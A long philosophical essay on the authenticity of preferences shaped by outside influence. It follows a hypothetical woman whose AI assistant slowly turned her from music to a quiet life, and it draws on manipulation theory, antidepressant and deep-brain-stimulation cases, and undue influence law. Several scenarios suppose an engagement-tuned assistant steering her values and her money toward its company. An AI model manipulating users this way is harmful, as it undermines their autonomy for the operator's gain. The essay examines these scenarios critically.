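Philosophers disagree about whether Diana's intention matters to Ernie's responsibility. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer points out that ordinary parents might conceive a child with quite specific plans for what he will do at thirty. Fischer thinks that if there are good general reasons to be a compatibilist, the parents' plans should not make anyone less inclined to hold the grown man responsible. *The Threat of Effective Intentions to Moral Responsibility in the Zygote Argument* (2014) argues instead that Diana's intention,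 together with the act by which she carries it out, marks a significant difference between Ernie and normal people.

Fischer's position is more convincing about ownership. If chance produced a zygote exactly like Ernie's in another universe exactly like his, the two men would have the same thoughts, doubts and friendships. It is hard to see how Ernie's love of gardening could be less his own because the goddess Diana wanted it. Her plan may give him a grievance against her that the other man doesn't have.

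Joris Graff's account of social media supports separating the complaint of manipulation from the question of whether the resulting choice was rational. In his example, Alice sees photos of her friends at parties, feels dissatisfied with her evenings at home, and buys concert tickets through an advertisement that appears just then. If her friend Brandon had happened to invite her while she was in the same mood, her decision might have been no more rational, but nobody would say that he manipulated her. The advertisement differs because the site's software had learned that people like Alice click on such advertisements after seeing such photos.

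When AI shapes people's preferences, it is hard to find anyone who intended the effect. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions of its own, each employee may sincerely deny having foreseen the effect, and few people want to base a complaint on the intentions of software. Graff therefore argues that influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. He compares it with exposing people to asbestos, which wrongs them even if they never develop cancer or no one can prove that the asbestos caused it.

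On this view too, the company may have wronged Mara even in version B. But just as someone can spend years in a building contaminated with asbestos and stay healthy, Mara can have been at risk of losing her autonomy without having lost it. Graff has given her friend a good complaint against the company, but not yet a reason to think the quiet life isn't Mara's own.

Experiments suggest that people care about more than intention when they judge manipulated agents. In a 2012 study, Chandra Sripada used a statistical model to find out why people call a manipulated man unfree. Their judgements depended largely on whether they thought the manipulation had corrupted his information or made him act against his deeper self. The incompatibilist's explanation, that he lacked ultimate control, accounted for much less. In seven experiments published in 2017, Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo found that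 people hold a manipulated person less responsible, especially when the manipulation bypasses his own mental states.

By these standards many people would probably judge Mara fairly free, since the assistant told her the truth and influenced her through her reasoning. But the participants judged freedom and responsibility for an action, usually a bad one, not whether someone's way of life was her own. Their judgements also show only what people think. Pereboom himself says that a compatibilist who does not share his reaction to the cases is not being irrational.

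### Would the influence have changed course?

The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested a better explanation of why the neuroscientists seem different from ordinary causes. Manipulators who want a result tend to adjust their methods until they get it. People assume that if Plum had been a little kinder, the neuroscientists would have made him more selfish, whereas in an ordinary life a little more kindness might have saved White. Pereboom answers with a case in which the neuroscientists can add exactly 15 units of selfishness. That is just enough to make Plum kill White, but it would have taken 16 if Plum had received good news that day. Pereboom thinks Plum is still not responsible.

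His answer may work for Plum, but Nahmias's point is useful for Mara because it concerns how an intention affects the person being influenced. If an influencer will keep trying until she gives in, her objections affect only which method succeeds. In Mele's example, the dean of a philosopher named Beth turned to brainwashers when persuasion failed, so Beth's good reasons for refusing did not change the outcome. Most parents would stop paying for violin lessons if their daughter kept hating the violin. A parent who would have tried bribes, then threats, then cutting her off from her friends is closer to the dean, even if the girl liked the violin from the start.

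This test also separates the versions of Mara's case, though not quite as expected. In version B, the assistant followed her ratings, so it would have stopped talking about rest if she had been unmoved and rated it poorly. In version A, the company wanted hours of conversation. If the case for quiet evenings had failed, a system tuned for hours would have tried something else, and it might have encouraged her music if she had liked talking about her practice sessions late into the night. Her objections could therefore have kept her in her career, but perhaps would not have stopped the assistant from taking up her evenings. Version A casts the most doubt on whether spending time with the assistant, which is part of what she now prefers, is her own choice.

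Control over many influences matters for a similar reason. B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* describes a community without force or punishment, whose members do whatever they want because they have been conditioned since childhood to want only what they can have. The philosopher Robert Kane, whom McKenna quotes, says that their wills are not their own because their controllers created their purposes. But nobody creates all of her own purposes, so by that reasoning nobody's will would be her own. A narrower reason is that almost nothing in the community could lead a member to object. An ordinary child meets people who disagree with her parents, such as a grandmother or a teacher. Mara's assistant controlled only its side of the conversation, but she also took much of what she heard elsewhere to it, so it could comment on each objection before she had thought about it.

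Whether an influencer can predict the result matters less. A sister may know for certain that her brother will love a novel, and his love for it is still his own when she gives it to him. Prediction does make influencers more responsible for what follows, and it lets them adjust their approach. Graff notes that social media systems can detect a passing mood from signs such as scrolling and cursor movements, and may learn to induce that mood and then exploit it. A mentor who notices that Mara is tired could also exploit that, but he may instead decide to leave the subject until morning.

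An influence that reaches millions of people doesn't by itself make anyone's preference less authentic, just as a song that everybody knows can still be someone's favourite. But that reach changes what a company can do without noticing or admitting it. If a small change in tone moves one user in a hundred towards staying at home, no user could detect it and no mentor would bother with it, but among ten million users it would move 100,000. Reach also makes it harder to find a dissenting voice like the grandmother's, because the people who might have disagreed with Mara may have been hearing the same things. A village with one church and one school could have the same effect on a child, so the line between manipulation and upbringing, if there is one, does not separate machines from families.

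Mara's friend could look for that line in the record of her conversations. He would find the evenings when she defended music and see what the assistant did next. It might have taken her argument seriously and let that affect what it said the following week. Or it might have agreed with her, waited a few days, and raised the subject again from another angle, as often as it took to change her mind.

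## Evidence from antidepressants, brain stimulation and enhancement drugs

Mara's assistant gave her reasons that she could answer, whereas a drug changes how a person feels, and sometimes what she wants, without any argument she could have resisted. Psychiatry therefore has real cases in which a person's wants changed without argument, which philosophers usually have to invent. Some patients say that treatment made them more themselves.

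### Tess, on and off Prozac

The best-known of these patients is Tess, whom the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described in *Listening to Prozac* (1993). She was the eldest of ten children in a poor family, brought up her brothers and sisters, and became a successful executive. She was badly depressed in her early thirties, after a married man ended their affair. Kramer first gave her imipramine, an older antidepressant, and after a month she told him, "I am myself again." But she still sobbed whenever he asked about the man, and negotiations with a union upset her more than they used to.

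When Prozac came on the market, Kramer switched her to it to complete her recovery. He did not mean to change her personality. Within weeks she was dating happily and never thought about the married man. She became firmer at work, lost some old friends and moved farther from her mother than she had ever lived before. She stopped the drug after about nine months and continued to do well. Eight months later, facing new union talks, she asked for it again, saying "I am not myself." Kramer wondered who she had been for the twenty or thirty years before Prozac.

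Tess had been off the drug for eight months when she said this, so its immediate effect on her mood can't explain her judgement. The drug had changed her standard. On imipramine she had been subdued and inhibited and had called that being herself, but now she felt much the same and regarded it as an ailment. Tess's case is a reason to doubt that a long break from the assistant would let Mara judge it by her old standards, as Mara's friend might hope.

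Tess may also have learned something. She had been tired for as long as she could remember, and Prozac gave her something to compare that with. Similarly, someone who gets her first glasses at thirty stops believing that distant trees are smudges, and we wouldn't say the optician implanted her new belief. Tess also still cared about much of what she had cared about before. Kramer wondered whether he had given her "a pill to cure warmheartedness", but she went on working for people in the housing projects, though she kept more time for herself.

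### Being true to a self or making one

Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, worried about transformations like hers. In his essays on Prozac he argued that a drug that gave him a better personality would still be troubling, because the personality would not be his. He also thought that unhappiness can be a sound judgement about one's life. He gave the example of an accountant in a Chicago suburb who looks at his house and his lawnmower and asks whether this is all there is. In Elliott's view the accountant is right to ask, and he loses something if Prozac makes him stop. Elliott (2011), in *Enhancement Technologies and the Modern Self*, adds that people's unease is often less about the technologies than about people's desires.

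David DeGrazia replied in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000) that people partly decide who they are rather than only discovering it, so a person can transform herself and still be true to herself. He later included this idea in his narrative theory, which requires self-creation to be autonomous and honest.

Tess's case is hard for Elliott. Her timidity had been with her longest, but it probably came from an abusive childhood and perhaps from an inherited tendency to depression, and it's not obvious why that should make it more her own than the changes a pill produced. DeGrazia can account for her more easily, at least for her second course of Prozac. Nobody planned the first transformation, but when she asked for the drug again she knew what it would do and wanted that. The accountant is harder for DeGrazia, who would have to ask whether he was being honest with himself when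 he took the pill.

DeGrazia's conditions for an autonomous project are that the person prefers it, identifies with that preference, and does not do so mainly because of influences she would find alienating on careful reflection. Thalberg and Friedman objected to Frankfurt that a person's reflection may be no more authentic than the desires she is reflecting on. Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope raise a similar objection, which *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) discusses. Tess's reflection, for example, relied on a standard she got from her first months on Prozac.

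### What drug trials have measured

Based on what he saw in his own practice, Kramer thought that only a "substantial minority" of patients changed as Tess did. Controlled trials have since tested the narrower question of whether antidepressants change scores on personality questionnaires.

*A Placebo-Controlled Test of the Effects of Paroxetine and Cognitive Therapy* (Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues, 2009) compared paroxetine, an antidepressant in the same class as Prozac, with a placebo and with cognitive therapy in adults with moderate to severe depression. It measured neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and low mood, and extraversion. After eight weeks, depression had fallen 75 per cent as much in the placebo group as in the drug group, Psychiatric News reported, but the placebo group's personality scores had hardly changed, while the drug group's had. If the scores had only followed mood,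 the placebo group's should have changed too. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* found that paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than placebo did after adjusting for psychological symptoms.

Other trials make the effect look less certain. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* tested a similar drug on healthy relatives of people with depression and found no major direct effect on neuroticism, although these volunteers had little neuroticism to begin with. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, Weiss, Ginige and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 59 depressed patients to escitalopram or to psilocybin, the psychedelic compound in magic mushrooms. Both groups became less neurotic and less impulsive, with no significant difference between them, and neuroticism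 was still lower six months later among those who replied. But every patient also had psychological support, no group took only a placebo, and the change on escitalopram depended partly on how much a patient had expected from it.

So antidepressants probably change some depressed people's traits by a route other than lifting their mood. The trials did not measure whether anyone came to care about different things. A woman who is less afraid of conflict may act on the values she always had, as Tess seems to have done with the union, or she may gradually stop valuing things she valued only out of fear. She would get the same score on a nervousness questionnaire in both cases.

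### A choice between mania and immobility

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a current to a chosen part of the brain. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Because they can turn the current down or off, they can remove the influence and ask the patient again, which the friend can't do with Mara.

Leentjens and colleagues reported the most discussed case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Three years after surgery for brain stimulation, a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease was in a manic state that medication did not control. He behaved chaotically, thought himself immensely important and ran up serious debts. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement came back, but he could no longer leave his bed. No setting gave him both a clear mind and the ability to move,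 so he could live either in a nursing home, lucid but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to look after himself.

The doctors judged the patient incompetent to decide while he was manic, so they relied on what he chose with the stimulation off. He chose the stimulation and the psychiatric ward, and was legally committed there.

The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that the patient might have felt authentic in the stimulated state and alienated without it. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it rests on her interpretation rather than on anything he said. He may just have hated being bedridden. *No going back?* draws the safer lesson that, because the mania was reversible, he could decide while competent about a condition he had already experienced. This removes most of the difficulty L. A. Paul raises about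 agreeing to an experience that will change what one cares about. Mara in version C, by contrast, had never tried the life she asked for.

But his consent only gives his doctors permission to keep the current on. It doesn't make a grand scheme he thinks up on the ward something he values, just as agreeing to an anaesthetic doesn't mean a man endorses what he mumbles under it.

### Patients who felt changed

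His case was extreme, but researchers have also interviewed more ordinary patients. Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues talked to 17 people with Parkinson's disease for *I Miss Being Me*, and some of them felt estranged from themselves after the operation. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients or relatives said the patient had become more impulsive, selfish or tearful. Some of these changes passed within months, and some exaggerated traits that had developed during the illness.

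Patients with psychiatric disorders often hope for a change in themselves. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports that people who had stimulation for long-standing depression wanted their old self back, but cautions against expecting a person to be the same after years of illness. For *Becoming more oneself?*, Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some thought the stimulation had made them more themselves, while others said particular behaviours felt alien.

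Gilbert and other colleagues later argued that philosophers had relied far too heavily on evidence like this. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found a growing number that discussed changes in personality, identity or authenticity after stimulation, but few first-hand studies to support them. Of the 64 they counted as first-hand, 43 did not support a direct link. They called the debate a speculative bubble and worried that it could frighten patients away from a useful operation.

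*Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* replies that claims about personality change are exaggerated but not baseless, since the interviews show effects on authenticity that differ from patient to patient. Both sides can be right, because small interview studies show that such experiences happen but give little reliable evidence of how often, or of whether the stimulation caused them rather than the disease or a change in medication. Data remain scarce. Of the 77 publications in a 2025 review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were opinion pieces or literature reviews and only two reported original quantitative data.

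### Changes that make sense to the person

Pugh and colleagues judge whether such changes are authentic without assuming a fixed inner self. They hold that a person's true self is made up of the values and rational beliefs she has that fit together, and that valuing something means believing it is good. On their view, a change is authentic if she can make sense of it in light of values she already had. For example, Scrooge gives up his miserliness because the ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, which he already thought was a bad way to die.

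People can change a great deal in this way, but only by relying on some parts of themselves while they change others.

Pugh and colleagues also separate traits from values. They describe a 70-year-old man who developed insistent sexual urges under stimulation and was dismayed by them each time they passed. The urges were not authentic, but he could still weigh them against the relief from his symptoms and decide whether to continue. A patient whom stimulation makes apathetic is more worrying. If she says she wants to keep the treatment because she doesn't care what else it does to her, the treatment has damaged the values she needs to decide about it. Pugh and colleagues would give her preference much less weight, especially if she says something different when the stimulation is off.

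On this account, a value can be someone's own even if it wasn't caused by a reason. Pugh and colleagues think a drug is more likely than talking therapy to produce changes that a patient can't make sense of, but they accept that it doesn't always do so. Tess had always wanted friends, love and some authority at work, so she could see her new confidence as a way of getting them, although nobody had argued her into it. If she had suddenly become indifferent to her siblings, nothing in her earlier values would have explained it.

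Like Noggle's idea of growth, the test doesn't handle slow change well. Mara can explain each change in her values, and Pugh and colleagues accept that a person may change all her values over time. Her situation is also more like the apathetic patient's than like that of the man with the urges, because the values that changed are the ones she would use to decide whether to keep the assistant.

### The "true self" and what people approve of

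In 2008 Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin published four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve various abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as feeling at ease with other people, than traits like concentration. When an advertising line presented the drug as enabling the real self instead of enhancing it, participants became more interested in changing a fundamental trait, and their preference for changing less fundamental ones disappeared. An assistant that told Mara it was only helping her become who she really was might have the same effect.

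Experiments on the "true self" suggest why such a phrase works. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found in 2014 that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad, and that which behaviour they chose depended on their own values. In the same year Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols reported that people treat moral traits as more essential to identity than memory or any other part of the mind. In a later study of patients with degenerative brain diseases, they found that damage to moral character did the most to make patients seem no longer themselves, while memory loss had no measurable effect.

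Pugh and colleagues point out that these habits of judgement don't show what the true self is, and that someone's true self might be nasty. But the habits do weaken appeals to feeling authentic. When Mara says she is more herself at 35, she may mostly be saying that she thinks the quiet life is better, and she learned how to judge that from the assistant. If so, her feeling adds little to her endorsement. Her friend has the same problem, because he admires musicians and so sees the real Mara in the one who practised. Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill have suggested that when a patient is torn between two sets of values, others should assume that the widely endorsed set is the authentic one. That would build the bias into the test, and Pugh and colleagues warn that talk of authenticity can disguise paternalism.

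A person's sense of whether a trait is their own is better evidence when it conflicts with their approval of the trait. A patient may like her new confidence but say it isn't really hers, and a man may be ashamed of his temper but admit that it is his. Both are doing more than praising or condemning the trait. Mara now disapproves of wanting an audience. If she hears the cello through the wall, has to leave the room, and says that this reaction is her own despite her disapproval, her friend should give that more weight than her contentment on all the other evenings.

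## How courts test whether a wish is a person's own

A judge who has to decide whether a gift or will expressed someone's own wishes usually does so after the influence has ended, and in a dispute about a will, the person who made it is dead. English judges use the doctrine of undue influence, which allows them to cancel a gift, contract or will if another person's influence produced it in a way the law does not accept. Over more than two centuries, they have settled which facts to look for and who has to prove them.

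### Miss Allcard's railway stock

Mary Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1871 and took vows of poverty and obedience. Its rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. She gave the superior, Miss Skinner, money and railway stock. She left in 1879 and sued about six years later to get her property back. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer. The first judge rejected her claim.

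The Court of Appeal, in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), agreed that nobody had pressed Allcard beyond what the vows and rules involved. But the judges thought a woman bound to obey her superior could not resist that pressure while it lasted, so she had been entitled to undo the gift. She still lost, because after leaving she had lawyers to advise her and did nothing for years, and two of the three judges took this as a decision to let the gift stand. The official law report, ICLR's *Allcard v. Skinner*, lists these grounds as "laches" and "acquiescence", the legal terms for waiting too long and for accepting what happened.

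### Trust, a surprising transaction and the burden of proof

Undue influence can be actual or presumed. Actual undue influence consists of overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat, according to a case report in Estates Gazette. Pressure in private is hard to prove, so judges will sometimes presume it. The House of Lords set out how this works in 2001, in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*, a group of appeals mostly about wives who had mortgaged their homes to secure their husbands' business debts. The steps are:

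1. The person who wants to undo the transaction shows that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained control over her.
2. She also shows that the transaction calls for an explanation, because their relationship does not readily account for its size or nature.
3. The other party then has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that she acted of her own free and independent will.

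Judges presume the first step is met in some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, but husbands and wives have to prove it. The second step excludes ordinary gifts such as birthday presents.

A court can set aside a gift even if the recipient did nothing wrong. In the Court of Appeal in 2002, Sir Martin Nourse complained of "continuing misconceptions" about this and cited Lord Justice Cotton's statement in *Allcard* that the court's reason for intervening is not that the recipient committed a wrongful act. In *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, as reported by Estates Gazette, a woman defending a gift stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. She lost because the judges acted on public policy. When ordinary motives could not explain a gift, they did not want influence that arises from trust to work against the person who trusts.

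### What independent advice can prove

The recipient's best evidence at the third step is usually that the giver had independent advice. In *Etridge* the judges were mainly concerned with lenders, who had influenced nobody but knew that a wife was taking on her husband's debts. A lender could protect itself by making sure a solicitor had advised her, normally without her husband in the room. Estates Gazette reports that the solicitor had to try to make sure she understood the nature and effect of the transaction. Unless he knew of special facts, he did not have to satisfy himself that nobody had influenced her or decide whether she was being wise.

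Since the Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*, a lender must also take these steps when a couple borrows together and more than a trivial part of the loan pays off one partner's debts. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) adds the decision to the line of leading cases.

Independent advice does not always protect the person who influenced the giver. Lord Nicholls observed in *Etridge* that a person can fully understand a large gift and still make it under undue influence. The adviser also has to know the relevant facts. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie bin Omar* (1929), an elderly woman gave almost everything she owned to the nephew who managed her affairs. An independent lawyer explained the gift to her without knowing that it was nearly all she had, and the judges set the gift aside.

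### Why wills are different

Suppose a widower trusts his carer completely. If he gives her his house while he is alive, she may have to prove that he acted freely, but if he leaves it to her in his will, his children have to prove that she coerced him. Courts do not presume coercion in disputes over wills, and Law Journals reports a case in which the judge required positive proof of coercion that overpowered the testator (the person making the will).

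Sir James Hannen gave the classic statement of the test in *Wingrove v Wingrove* (1885). He gave the jury the example of a companion who encourages a man in bad habits, gains a hold over him and ends up in his will. Hannen found this shocking, but held that it was not undue influence if the man truly meant to leave the companion his property. Undue influence requires coercion, though not necessarily force. In *Hall v Hall* (1868), Sir James Wilde said that a testator "may be led but not driven", and his examples of coercion included nagging that a sick or timid person gives in to for the sake of peace.

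In *Parfitt v Lawless* (1872), judges gave a reason for this difference. Someone who receives a gift takes part in the transaction and can fairly be required to explain it, but someone who inherits may not have known the will existed. The people with the most influence over a testator are also very often those he has most reason to provide for.

Few challenges therefore succeed. In *Craig v Lamoureux* (1920), the judges held that the facts must be inconsistent with any explanation other than undue influence. Anna Rea left her house to her daughter Rita, who looked after her, and not to her sons, who she said had abandoned her. The trial judge accepted that she had the mental capacity to make a will and knew what it said, but found that Rita had coerced her, according to a barrister's paper for New Square Chambers' *Three Books Conference 2024* (2024). The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2024.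 According to Law Journals, the judges held that forceful people do not routinely exercise undue influence, that Anna's dependence was not by itself evidence of it, and that persuasion would explain Rita's silence about the will just as well as coercion. But in *Schrader v Schrader* (2013), a judge had set a will aside without direct evidence of coercion. Howes Percival's *Undue influence and the need to prove coercion* lists the testator's vulnerability and the main beneficiary's forceful personality among the factors that persuaded him.

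### The Law Commission's proposal

The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, suggested a middle course in *Modernising Wills Law* (2025). Under clause 15 of its draft Bill, someone challenging a will would need evidence that gives reasonable grounds to suspect undue influence. To decide whether the evidence is enough, the judge would have to consider how the suspected person behaved when the will was made, any relationship of influence between that person and the will-maker, and the circumstances of the will. The judge could then find undue influence unless someone proved that it had not happened.

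The Commission's argument is about evidence. Influence of this kind usually happens "behind closed doors" (quoted in Today's Family Lawyer, *Marriage, cohabitation and undue influence amongst key recommendations*), and the suspected person is "best placed to speak to their own role" (quoted in Hull & Hull, *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence*, 2025). The judges in *Parfitt* reasoned the other way, worrying about beneficiaries who knew nothing. The requirement of reasonable grounds partly meets that worry, because a legacy alone would not give rise to suspicion. The Commission's 2017 proposal was closer to *Etridge*. It began with a relationship of influence and, as Today's Wills and Probate explains, would have conclusively presumed one for gifts to solicitors or doctors.

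The draft Bill would change who has to prove undue influence, but the term would still mean overpowering a testator's volition "without convincing the testator's judgment".

The government has not yet acted on the proposal. Its agreement with the Commission required a full response by 16 May 2026, and it missed that deadline, according to National Law Review's *One Year and Counting* (2026). A House of Lords committee wrote to complain on 29 October, according to Macfarlanes' *The Justice And Home Affairs Committee Calls Out The Government Delays* (2026). The minister, Sarah Sackman, replied that work was "actively progressing" and that a response would come as soon as possible. Her remarks, reported in Rose's *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* (2026), were mostly about electronic wills and included no commitment on undue influence.

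### California's four factors

California's legislature wrote a broader test into section 15610.70 of the Welfare and Institutions Code, and section 86 of the Probate Code applies it to wills. The test defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. Judges must consider how vulnerable the person was, what authority the influencer appeared to have, what tactics the influencer used, and how fair the result was. Vulnerability can include isolation, emotional distress and dependency. Tactics can include affection, haste, secrecy and control over someone's access to information. Fairness can depend on how far the result departs from what the person previously intended. An unfair result alone does not prove undue influence.

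An English judge in a wills case has to distinguish persuasion from coercion. A Californian judge can find that persuasion went too far, which lets the court address subtler influence but makes the limit harder to know in advance. Californian judges can also shift the burden of proof to a beneficiary if the beneficiary had the testator's trust, actively helped to procure the will and profited unduly from it.

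### What judges look at instead of a true self

The court in *Allcard* did not have to decide whether the real Mary Allcard was the devout sister of 1871 or the woman who left in 1879. Lord Eldon had set the approach in *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807), where he said that the question was not whether the giver knew what she was doing but "how the intention was produced". That makes the law of gifts a kind of historical account of autonomy, though judges seldom try to reconstruct the giver's thinking. They look at who she trusted, what chance that person had to influence her, what resulted, and whether anyone outside the relationship talked to her first. Most of these facts can be established without relying on her opinion of the gift, an advantage that relational accounts of autonomy also claim.

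The presumption addresses influence that may have happened out of sight. If the recipient cannot show that the giver acted freely, the gift fails, even if she did. Judges accept that they will sometimes undo a sincere gift because otherwise people would be unprotected from anyone careful enough to influence them in private. A successful challenge may therefore show only that the recipient, who had the better chance to keep evidence, could not prove that the wish was the giver's own.

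Philosophers rarely say who should bear the burden of proof about a preference. Mara's friend tends to put the burden on Mara, by asking her to show that her preference for a quiet life is her own. A judge in a dispute about a gift would put it on the company.

### Mara's money

Suppose that at 35 Mara gives most of her savings to the company that runs her assistant, or leaves them to the company in her will.

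| Rule | Who has to prove what | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| English gift | Mara proves trust and a gift that calls for explanation; the company then proves that she acted freely | She can probably recover the money, unless she had good outside advice |
| English will today | Her family proves coercion | The will stands |
| English will under the draft Bill | Her family shows grounds for suspicion; the company may then have to prove that it did not overpower her | The will probably stands, because the assistant convinced her |
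| Californian will | Her family normally proves excessive persuasion and an unfair result | Uncertain; her isolation and the assistant's affectionate manner would count against the company |

For the gift, a judge would first have to decide whether trusting the assistant amounts to trusting the company. There is a good argument that it does, since the company controls the assistant and receives the money. The assistant's honesty would not be a complete defence. The law firm Sinclair Gibson notes that for lifetime gifts even "simply honest advice" can count as undue influence when it comes from someone in a position of influence.

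Versions A and B would come out the same way, because Mara would not need to show that the company intended anything. Version D would too, if she gave the money to her mentor, whose position would resemble Miss Skinner's. In version C, Mara asked to have her ambitions changed but did not mention her savings. Judges developed the presumption for mentors, though the result in version D may surprise people who are sure that the human mentor is harmless.

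The will is harder to challenge, although Mara's state of mind may be the same. Her assistant is uncomfortably similar to Hannen's bad companion, who he thought could keep the legacy. Coercion would be plausible only if the assistant had done something like turn cold every evening until she gave in and changed her will to get its companionship back. The software's transcript would at least record this, which reduces the Law Commission's worry about what happens in private. But the company that runs the assistant holds the transcript, which is a good reason to require the company to explain what happened.

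### Where the legal tests stop working

Under these rules, a judge can do little about Mara's change of life. A judge can order the return of a gift, which has a date, a recipient and a value, but a preference for quiet evenings has none of these, and nobody can give Mara back the years between 25 and 35. The judges in *Allcard* dealt with the railway stock but did not address whether Allcard's eight years of religious life had been her own.

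The *Etridge* test also fails at its second step. Mara could easily prove the first, since ten years of conversations would show how much she trusted the assistant. But a wish for a quiet life does not call for an explanation in the way that giving away one's savings does. If judges counted it as surprising because she used to want the opposite, as the Californian factor about previous intentions might suggest, every convert and career-changer would have to explain themselves. The company's gain does not help either, because it is spread over monthly subscription payments, none of which looks odd, though a lifetime subscription bought on the assistant's advice might.

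English judges sometimes protect how a person lives as well as what she owns. In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), which concerned an elderly couple and the son who lived with them, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the High Court can step in when pressure from someone else overrides the choices of a vulnerable adult who has mental capacity. The main aim of the power is to let the person decide free of that pressure, for instance by restraining whoever applies it. This works when the pressure stops once that person has gone, but Mara has already had a weekend to decide without the assistant, and she decided the same thing.

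The friend could draw on *Allcard*, where the judges gave little weight to what Miss Allcard agreed to inside the sisterhood but a great deal to what she did, or failed to do, after she left. By that standard, Mara's ten contented years count for little so far, because she has never left. If she spent a year or two away, with other people to talk to, and still wanted the quiet life, that would count for much more.

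### Advice from someone who uses the same assistant

Mara's friend might suggest that she see a lawyer before giving away her savings, and the lawyer might use the same AI system to prepare. He would still be formally independent, since the company does not employ him and gains nothing through him. That may be good enough for the narrow task in *Etridge*, because he can check whether the gift is irrevocable and how much it leaves her to live on. If the system got either wrong, it would be a mistake rather than bias.

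She may have difficulty getting a second opinion on her reasons. If her lawyer asks the same system whether her wish to support the company sounds sensible, the lawyer may repeat the argument that persuaded her, and she will think it comes from someone detached. The sisterhood had an explicit rule against consulting outsiders, which kept Miss Allcard from hearing other opinions. If she and her lawyer share an adviser, the same thing could happen without any rule and without anyone noticing.

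Before giving such advice any weight, a judge could ask whether the beneficiary runs the system, whether the system drew on its memory of Mara, and whether the lawyer formed a view before consulting it. Under *Inche Noriah*, a judge could also ask what the lawyer knew. The lawyer's advice in that case was inadequate because he did not know how much the woman was giving away. Mara's lawyer would have a similar problem if he did not know that the company had tuned the assistant, or that her ratings had steered it. Using a rival company's system would remove the conflict of interest but might not change the opinion, since different companies' systems can favour the same answers. Advice from a lawyer who met her alone, asked why she wanted to give the money and relied on his own experience of people who had regretted such gifts would be much better evidence that the wish was her own.

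## Can people test standards that the influencer helped to form?

A lawyer who has never used Mara's assistant can tell her what she would lose by giving away her savings, but he is less able to tell her whether the life she wants is her own. Perhaps nobody can, since she now judges that life by standards the assistant helped to form. People who say that nobody can tell her may mean that there is an answer nobody can find, or that there is no answer.

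### No way to know, or nothing to know

Nobody will ever learn what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, but the question has an answer. The same question about Hamlet has no answer, because Shakespeare never wrote one and there is no more to Hamlet than the play. If Mara's question is like the one about Caesar, better records and tests would help. If it is like the one about Hamlet, no evidence could settle it, and people would have to decide what to say.

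Neither possibility is much of a problem for Frankfurt's account, because the answer depends on what Mara wholeheartedly wants now, and she and the people around her can mostly find that out. Oshana's account also depends on facts that others can check, such as who has power over Mara.

Other accounts imply that there is an answer but make it hard to find. On Mele's test, the answer depends on whether something bypassed Mara's capacities during those ten years, but much of the evidence may be gone or held by the company. On the revisability view, it depends on whether she can change her mind, an ability she may never have used.

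Christman's 2009 test and Brandt's may give no answer about whether a preference is a person's own, because reflection can reach more than one conclusion. Schechtman's narrative account may also give none when two different stories fit all the facts of a life.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, draw the same distinction for engineers who want an AI system to do what a person really wants. They doubt that someone whose preferences change has one "true reward function", a single measure of how good each outcome is by her own standards. Even if she has one, they argue, nobody is likely to discover it. Her answers about what she wants reflect hunger, mood and mistaken beliefs. Correcting for these would take a complete theory of human bias, and nobody can put her in ideal conditions where her answers would need no correction.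 Either way, engineers have to work with answers that change.

### Why approval is weak evidence

Suppose Mara could score a year of each life. By her standards at 25, music scores 10 and the quiet life scores 4. By her standards at 35, music scores 2 and the quiet life scores 12.

By her old standards, music scores 10 and the quiet life 4, so if she had kept them and stayed in music, she would be glad of her choice. By her new standards, the quiet life scores 12 and music 2, so she is glad of the quiet life. She approves of whichever life she has because her standards changed along with it, so she can't test those standards by whether she approves. She can't test them by how strongly she approves either, because the old margin of 6 points and the new margin of 10 both come from the standards in question.

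Mara's friend can work out how much her approval of her life should count as evidence that her values are authentic. In a hypothetical group of 200 people who have changed as much as Mara, 100 have authentic values and 100 have implanted ones. If 90 in each group approve of their lives, then 180 people approve and half of them have authentic values. So if the friend began by thinking Mara's values were equally likely to be authentic or implanted, learning that she approves of her life should not change his estimate.

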